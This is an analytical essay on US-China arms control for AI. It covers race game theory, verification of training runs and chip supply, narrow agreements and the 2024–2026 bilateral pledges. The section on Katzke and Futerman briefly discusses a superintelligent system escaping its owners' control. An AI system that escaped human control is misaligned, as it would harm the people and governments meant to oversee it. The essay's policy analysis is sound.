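| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High for the best models, lower for copying and using them |
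| Time available | Treaties took decades | Treaties took decades | Possibly shorter |

Dasdan thinks the biggest barrier to an agreement on AI is that nobody can separate military AI from economic AI. If governments stopped competing militarily, companies would still race to build better models, and if companies slowed down, governments would push them to continue. He also points out that the chemical and nuclear treaties came after armies had used the weapons, so governments could learn from what happened. He argues that governments would need rules for transformative AI before anyone deployed it.

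The comparison makes AI look worse than it should. The first three dimensions largely reflect one fact, that AI is useful to both armies and companies, so tallying the dimensions on which AI does badly counts it three times. The comparison also puts chemical and biological weapons in one column, although Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 and kept chemical ones. Probably nothing could replace AI as a whole, just as nothing could replace electricity, but particular uses of AI can have substitutes, as the cable-guided drones show.

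A bigger problem is that Dasdan compares AI only with weapons that states agreed to restrain. Without any failed negotiations in the comparison, we can't tell which of the eight dimensions made agreement possible. He rates nuclear weapons as having high strategic value and only partial substitutes, but the superpowers still limited them.

### Limits on a central weapon

START I made the Soviet Union scrap half of its heavy missiles, so great military value alone doesn't rule out agreement. But the nuclear precedent for AI agreements is weaker than it seems.

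The superpowers could accept ceilings on their arsenals because they already had more warheads than they needed to retaliate. AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful, since an army or a company can usually find a use for a better model or more copies of the one it has.

Nuclear limits also saved money. In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals can reach a deal because an arms race wastes resources they could share instead. Suppose two countries would each spend 100 on a race. If they spend it on missiles that only offset each other, each saves 100 by stopping. If they spend it on data centres that earn 90 from customers, each saves only 10. If the data centres earn 120, each loses 20 by stopping, even before any military loss.

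Even the nuclear limits lapsed when New START expired without a successor. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, writes that the three major nuclear powers are building AI into their command systems, which would be harder for inspectors to monitor than missiles.

A better reply to the pessimists is that an agreement on AI wouldn't have to cover all of AI. Lamberth and Scharre say that banning AI from warfare would be like nineteenth-century governments declaring "No industrialization". Those governments did restrict some products of industry, such as exploding bullets, and they and their successors tried to restrict submarines and aircraft, with mixed success. The relevant value for an AI agreement is likewise that of the particular use or system states would give up, which may be much less than the value of AI in general. But if states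 give up little, the agreement may also change little, as was the case with SALT I.

### A lead that might last

The argument about lasting leads is different because it applies even if both countries would be safer without a race. A country with the best AI could use it to develop still better AI, and might eventually pull so far ahead that no rival could catch up. If its government expects this, restraint would mean giving up a permanent advantage in return for protection from a rival it expects to beat anyway.

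A small calculation shows how much depends on whether the lead lasts. Two countries can both hold back, which leaves each where it is, or they can race. The winner of the race gains 100, the loser loses 100, and each spends 20 on racing. If the leader's chance of winning is p, its expected result is

100p − 100(1 − p) − 20 = 200p − 120

The leader prefers to race if p is above 0.6. At 0.7, it expects to gain 20, while its rival expects to lose 60 and would much rather have an agreement. If the chances are even, both expect to lose 20 and prefer restraint. But if each government believes its own chance of winning is 70%, both will race, although they can't both be right.

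Now suppose leads are temporary, so winning is worth only 5 and losing is worth −5. The leader's expected result becomes 10p − 25, which is negative even if it is certain to win, so neither country would want to race.

Dasdan argues that AI leads are temporary because people can copy or steal a model, or discover the same methods independently. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with strong reasoning, along with smaller models trained to imitate it, which suggested that new capabilities could spread quickly. Dasdan also argues that a hasty race could endanger the winner.

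Military history offers some support. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years. Its lead in multiple warheads lasted only a few years before the Soviet Union began putting them on its own, larger missiles.

But these precedents may not apply to AI, because AI can help with AI research, whereas the atomic bomb didn't help design the next bomb. Governments also act on what they expect, and the American memorandum aims for an "enduring" advantage. This may be partly rhetoric, but if it isn't, the leading country would see little point in a mutual limit until it became less confident of staying ahead.

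Daley accepts that this problem applies even to a much weaker agreement, in which rivals only warn each other about what they are building. A country that is behind would welcome the warning, but a leading country that expected to stay ahead would have no reason to provide it. The leading country might prefer a cap that froze its advantage, but its rival would have good reason to refuse, as Moscow did when President Johnson proposed a missile freeze in 1964.

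Graham reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That is a reason not to slow down alone, but it has little bearing on a limit that binds both sides.

### Inspecting a technology that is everywhere

Vaynman and Volpe forecast that AI will fall into the dead zone, their category for widely used technologies whose military uses are hard to recognise. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI from the outside, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the software, so inspectors would have to examine how each system works. But because so many weapons and products will use the same kind of AI, even a limited inspection could reveal something about many of them. Vaynman and Volpe expect this problem to remain even after governments understand what AI can do.

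But AI might not belong in their data. If it is more like electricity, which they left out, than like a drone, states may fail to limit it because it is too useful, whether or not anyone could inspect it.

The forecast is still plausible for AI inside weapons. Lamberth and Scharre note that a "smart" weapon can look the same as a "dumb" one, and that a government could change the software after inspectors left. Devices that continuously monitored the software would help, but a routine update just before a war might then look like a violation.

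The long computation that produces a large model, called a training run, should be easier to monitor. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. To check a run's size, monitors might need to know how many chips a country has, how they are connected and how busy they are. They could then work out how quickly the country could increase its computing power and which sites did secret work.

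Inspectors would also learn about shortages. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that AI "is getting put into everything" and that this scared him, mainly because there wasn't enough computing capacity. Rivals already know from this remark that the Pentagon is short of computing power, but inspectors could find out how short. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would learn the same about its own supplies.

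Better technology won't necessarily solve this. Vaynman (2021) warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that tools such as small satellites and AI don't always make arms control easier, because they change how much states can learn about each other. Daley extends this point by describing a feedback loop. An AI system that can spot a banned training run can also draw other conclusions from the same records, especially if it combines them with satellite images and data on electricity use and hiring. A rival could also store the records and analyse them later with better AI. The inspected country therefore provides less information. The other side becomes less sure that the country is complying and asks for more information, while domestic opponents of the agreement treat every remaining doubt as proof that it can't work.

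The earlier inequality, R > V + qH + D, illustrates the loop. For the central weapon (R = 30, V = 20, H = 40), suppose the chance of unseen cheating, q, is 0.2 and the harm from disclosed secrets, D, is 1. The right-hand side is then 29, and the state just agrees to give the weapon up. If better analysis halves q to 0.1 but raises D to 7, the right-hand side rises to 31 and the state refuses. If both sides then share less data, so that D falls to 2 but q rises to 0.25, the right-hand side rises to 32 and the state still refuses.

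Whether the loop would happen in practice is uncertain. The INF Treaty's limited factory inspections at Votkinsk are the closest precedent for the monitoring Daley wants. He thinks AI monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected country check what it has revealed. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks. Nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state, and scientists took two decades to develop monitoring for a nuclear test ban.

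### Counting chips

Large training runs are hard to hide, which is the most practical reply to the inspection problem. They take thousands of specialised chips, which need a lot of power and cooling and come from a supply chain with few suppliers at key points. Lamberth and Scharre describe how, in October 2022, the United States used its companies' hold on chipmaking equipment to restrict the advanced AI chips that China could buy, including chips from factories in other countries. They argue that such controls can work despite some smuggling, because a few chips are not enough to train a leading model.

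An agreement covering all training runs above a certain size would also avoid having to distinguish military from civilian AI, much as the INF Treaty banned missiles regardless of their warheads. But the INF Treaty cost the civilian economy almost nothing, whereas a cap on large training runs would directly restrict some of the world's most valuable companies. Including civilian runs would therefore make the limit easier to check but raise its economic cost. A requirement to declare training runs would cost much less than a cap but would also restrain AI development less.

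The size of a training run is also a poor long-term measure of what a model can do, because researchers keep reducing the compute (chips and computing time) needed to get the same result. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a model that takes 100 units of compute to train today would take about 40 in a year and 6 in three years. If a treaty covered only training runs above 50 units, an equally capable model could be trained outside its limits within a year.

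Today's models may improve at a different rate, but any steady improvement would cause the same problem. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to agree on each change, and monitors would have to watch many more companies and universities. Efficiency gains matter much more if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability from spreading than if it is to slow down whoever is ahead, because the most advanced models would probably still need the largest training runs.

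Some abilities don't require a new training run. Daley points out that reasoning models can do more when they spend longer computing an answer. Monitors could track the compute used to run models as well as to train them, but this would expose more commercial and secret work to them. They would also have to act quickly, because a country can copy a finished model in moments. If they discovered a banned training run only after the model had been copied, they would know the other side had cheated but could no longer keep it from having the model.

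### Rules about conduct

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments may still be able to agree on what a rival does when they can't limit what it owns. Countries could, for example, set rules for how close an uncrewed armed ship may come to other vessels, and anyone nearby could see any violation. Lamberth and Scharre also suggest that governments worried about swarms ban all small armed drones, rather than only those with AI.

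Such rules would require no access to anyone's software, but they would leave out some of the most dangerous uses. A rival couldn't see from outside whether a country had put AI in charge of part of its nuclear command system. A violation might be discovered only after it had done damage, and a software update could change a weapon's behaviour overnight.

Lamberth and Scharre find that armies have generally obeyed complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Most rules on how to use AI would allow it in some circumstances, like the restraint on bombing cities that collapsed after an accident in 1940, so the historical record is discouraging for wartime. Such rules would probably work better in peacetime, when a government has time to find out whether an incident was an accident. But they would not slow the development of more capable models, so a government that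 feared a rival's lasting lead would still have a strong reason to race to build them.

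## The case that rivals can still agree on limits to AI

Some optimists reject the pessimists' assumption that a country gains by having the most powerful AI. They argue that such a system would endanger whoever built it, so a government would rather go without one as long as its rivals did too. Others accept that AI as a whole is too useful to limit, and look for particular uses that governments could give up without losing much.

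### A weapon that endangers its owner

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental work) would defeat its own purpose.

Katzke and Futerman take their premises from the people who favour a race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require the system to arrive as a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or step in to stop it. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or a rival could still threaten to retaliate. The second premise is that governments understand all this and act rationally to protect their survival, rather than to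 expand. Katzke and Futerman don't argue for either premise, but try to show that anyone who accepts both should oppose a race.

Their first reason is the risk of war. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong motive to attack the other side's data centres and chip factories before the AI system is finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping that the victim would not start a nuclear war over them. A country could escape this danger if its rivals didn't realise what was at stake, but then it would have no need to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

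The second reason is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but a system able to defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's army too. The sudden leap in the first premise would also leave engineers very little time to learn to control the system. Finally, even a system that obeyed its operators would give a few people overwhelming power over their own country, so an American project meant to protect democracy might end democracy in the United States.

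### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. Supporters of a race can accept all the dangers above and still think the race is unavoidable if they see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

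The first table uses their payoffs, with the American payoff first in each pair.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second table, with invented numbers, changes only the payoff from racing alone, which rises from 2 to 12.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
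| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| United States races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States should race even if it is certain that China will hold back, because it gets 12 from racing and only 10 from holding back. In the trust dilemma, it should race only if it is fairly sure that China will. If the probability that China holds back is p, the United States can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, so the United States needs to be only about 11% sure that China will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

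The result depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be more than 50% sure that China would cooperate. If it were above 10, even certainty would not be enough.

Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. So it builds, despite the risk of human extinction. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%. The United States would therefore have to be more than 90% sure that China would comply, compared with 11% in the earlier example.

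### If leaders doubt the danger

In that example, the less dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is, the better verification has to be. A government that put the chance of losing control at 1% would need to be more than 99% sure that its rival was holding back, while one that put it at 50% would need to be only 50% sure. The risk of war would add to the danger of building superintelligence and make restraint easier, but only if leaders believed in that risk too.

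It isn't clear that rivals believe winning the AI race would probably destroy the winner. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying of the competition with China that "whoever wins AI wins". He may have been talking about economic competition, but someone who held that belief would not describe the race this way.

One government's doubts about its rival can be enough to start a race. Suppose Chinese leaders accept the whole argument but think there is a 95% chance that Washington doesn't and will race. They can then put the chance of American restraint at no more than 5%, below even the 11% in the first table, so they should race too.

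Leaders might also believe in the danger but think the prize is worth the risk. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that states want security rather than dominance. Their third danger also threatens a country's institutions, but not necessarily the people in charge of the project, who might welcome the extra power. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew largely because a few scientists and generals had something to gain from it, and a superintelligence project could attract similar support.

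In the inequality R > V + qH + D, V is what a state loses through its own restraint. In the trust dilemma, V depends on what the rival does. For the United States, V is 1 if China races but −8 if China holds back, because the United States then gains by holding back too. By contrast, Nixon thought the United States could do without biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. A treaty against superintelligence would therefore be consistent with the low-value thesis if both governments thought they would be worse off owning one. But it would refute the pessimists' assumption that a very powerful technology must also be very valuable to its owner.

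### The concession about ordinary AI

Katzke and Futerman also rely on Vaynman and Volpe's theory, and accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But they think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect. It would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy would depend yet on a system that hadn't been built. A government could also keep its training computers separate from those running military AI, so that inspectors would learn less about its military.

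This is probably too optimistic about how easily the projects can be told apart. Private companies are building the largest data centres to train models they intend to sell, and a superintelligent model might look like the next product until late in its development. Katzke and Futerman admit that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power, but they think political will is the bigger obstacle.

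The argument may not apply if AI improves gradually. No country would then gain a decisive advantage, which would remove the special reason to race and much of the special reason to stop. Governments would again have to decide how to handle a technology that is useful, somewhat dangerous and widespread.

### Uses that governments could give up

Katzke and Futerman suggest separate agreements for narrower military systems, such as autonomous drones and AI that can design biological weapons. The table compares five possible agreements. The ratings are rough judgements because governments publish little about what they would lose under each one.

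| Agreement | Value forgone | Substitutes | Can a rival check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine control of nuclear launch | Low for a state whose forces can survive a first strike | Human officers; missiles on submarines | Hardly at all |
| Limits on some autonomous weapons | High for small drones, lower for weapons that could start a war | Remote control; cable-guided drones | Poorly, apart from visible conduct |
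| No AI help for non-state attackers | Low for governments, higher for some companies | Governments keep their own experts and tools | Partly, by testing released models |
| Incident reporting | Very low | None needed | Only if an incident becomes visible |
| Notice of very large training runs | Moderate, and higher for the leader | More efficient runs below the threshold | Fairly well, because the sites are large |

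Governments have found it relatively easy to disavow letting an algorithm decide to launch nuclear weapons, as Perry World House points out, though they have not formally renounced it. A state with missiles on submarines can wait for a human decision because some of its weapons would survive an attack. In the 1980s, though, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to let a few officers in a bunker order retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership. Its designers considered leaving out the officers but decided against it. A country with fewer missiles, or more fear of a sudden attack on its capital, might find full automation more tempting than the United States does.

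A ban on machine launch would also not cover more useful forms of AI. Armies could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, and a false warning could lead a human officer to make the same mistake as a machine. A ban that covered those uses would reduce the danger more, but it would also require armies to give up more military value.

Autonomous weapons are harder to limit. Drones that can steer themselves past jamming have proved useful in Ukraine, so neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give them up. Governments would give up much less by agreeing not to let an uncrewed ship or aircraft fire first at another country's forces in peacetime without a human order, because few of them want a machine to start a war. Other countries would see the shot, although they might not be able to tell whether a human had ordered it.

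Stopping terrorists and criminals from using AI to make pathogens or attack computer networks may be the best of the five. Both governments would gain a lot while losing little military power. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for similar reasons. Experts in either country could test whether the other's public models give dangerous help. The burden would fall mainly on companies, especially those that let anyone download and modify their models, because they can't control how people use them afterwards. Governments would want to keep their own hacking tools, so an agreement would probably have to exclude state attacks.

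Incident reporting would require even smaller concessions. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel that would impose no enforceable commitments and give neither country an advantage. It would cover malfunctions, theft, loss of control and misuse by non-state actors, but would exclude clearly hostile acts by either state. It could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, though admitting to a malfunction could show a rival where a system was weak.

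Notice of large training runs is the only one of the five that concerns frontier AI development. It would also be the easiest to check, but the leading country would have little reason to agree to it.

Fast technical change could make any of these agreements obsolete. Perry World House argues that people overstate this problem because armies absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could still be useful for years. This argument is more convincing for nuclear command systems, which governments change cautiously, than for drones in wartime.

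### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. China-US Focus reported that the talks produced no concrete decisions or joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's written account. This is the clearest promise of restraint the two countries have made about AI, but it is one sentence in a meeting summary. It doesn't define human control or provide any way to check compliance.

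Official talks then lapsed. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new government dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such a dialogue.

In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where the American side proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Xi then visited Washington for a summit, which ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the two governments published very similar texts, which said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and set up a communication channel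 for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both texts. The main difference is that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers.

The September commitments are therefore well documented, but they set no limits on either country's AI. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation. They include no means of verification or enforcement. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported Bessent's statement that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), but that statement isn't evidence of what the talks achieved.

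The evidence for a further agreement at Shenzhen is weaker still. The day after Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". But Bessent also said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. This second promise is much broader and could affect every self-steering drone, while the first might affect none.

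The Chinese state media account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it presents this as his view rather than a joint commitment and doesn't mention military decisions. It also reports Trump calling for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) lists nothing on AI among the contents of the declaration that the two presidents made with Vladimir Putin that day.

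Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. Leaders sometimes reach unwritten understandings, and the superpowers stopped testing anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s without a treaty. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Officials carrying out an unwritten promise also have no text to follow, and a later government could reasonably deny that the promise existed.

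### Promises that may cost nothing

So far the record fits the low-value thesis quite well. The United States and China have made a written promise about nuclear launch, which neither seems to want to hand to a machine, and have agreed to talk about everything else. The United States had already committed in 2022 to keeping humans involved in all steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement therefore required nothing new of Washington, which makes it very shallow for the United States by Downs and colleagues' standard. It may have required more of Beijing, but we would need to see China's private plans to know.

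Bessent defended the Shenzhen pledge by saying it had "nothing to do with competition" over AI. That may have helped the two presidents agree, but it also suggests that he didn't expect the pledge to reduce the United States' lead. On the day the presidents met, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a much wider disagreement about regulation.

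The order of the agreements is evidence against the idea that the ability to check compliance decided which promises came first. If it had, the two countries should have begun with large training runs, the easiest of the five to monitor, and left nuclear launch until last, but they did the opposite. How much each government had to give up explains the order better, since a government that gives up nothing it wants has little reason to worry about inspectors.

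Shared danger explains the 2024 statement about as well as low military value does, because an accidental nuclear war would be the worst result of a military AI failure. Machine control of nuclear launch is both dangerous and easy to do without, so the statement doesn't favor either explanation. Fear of escalation has also kept unofficial talks going. Brookings (2026) attributes the survival of its own dialogue with Chinese experts to mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

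Agreements that require little of either side could still lead to ones that require more. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty that August, and agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972. But the same wish to avoid war may have produced all three. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on a closer precedent, the regular talks between the American and Chinese militaries about safety at sea. They think such talks can last if officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see some practical benefit. China nevertheless cancelled the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI incident channel suspended in the same way would be unavailable during a political crisis, when both sides would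 need it most.

### What would count against each side

More declarations about human control would do little to refute the pessimists, who already expect governments to make promises that require no sacrifice. The best evidence against them would be a written agreement that made the United States or China delay, shrink or expose something its officials wanted, and that both countries kept for several years. A cap on the largest training runs would qualify if it forced companies to change their plans. It should be easier to judge whether plans changed than it was for Cold War missiles, because large technology companies tell investors how much they expect to spend and satellite images can show whether they build the data centres.

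An agreement only to announce training runs would be weaker evidence, though it would count for more if the leading country accepted it and gave its rival new information.

Katzke and Futerman's argument would be seriously weakened if leaders became convinced that superintelligence threatened their own countries, could monitor each other reasonably well, and raced anyway. A serious accident might create those conditions. Slowing down together in response would support the trust dilemma as a model, but if each government sped up to get through the dangerous period first, the prisoner's dilemma would look like the better model. A race between leaders who still doubted the danger would be much weaker evidence, because the argument assumes that they understand it.

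The case for narrow limits has an easier test, which it could fail soon. Bessent's narrower pledge would leave most American and Chinese weapons alone. If the two governments can't put it in writing within the next few years, then having to give up little military power isn't enough to get an agreement, even when both presidents say they favour one. The incident channel will be tested the first time an AI system in one country causes serious damage in the other. The two governments designed the channel only to tell each other about such incidents, so it will have failed if the country responsible stays silent or its rival hears first from the news.
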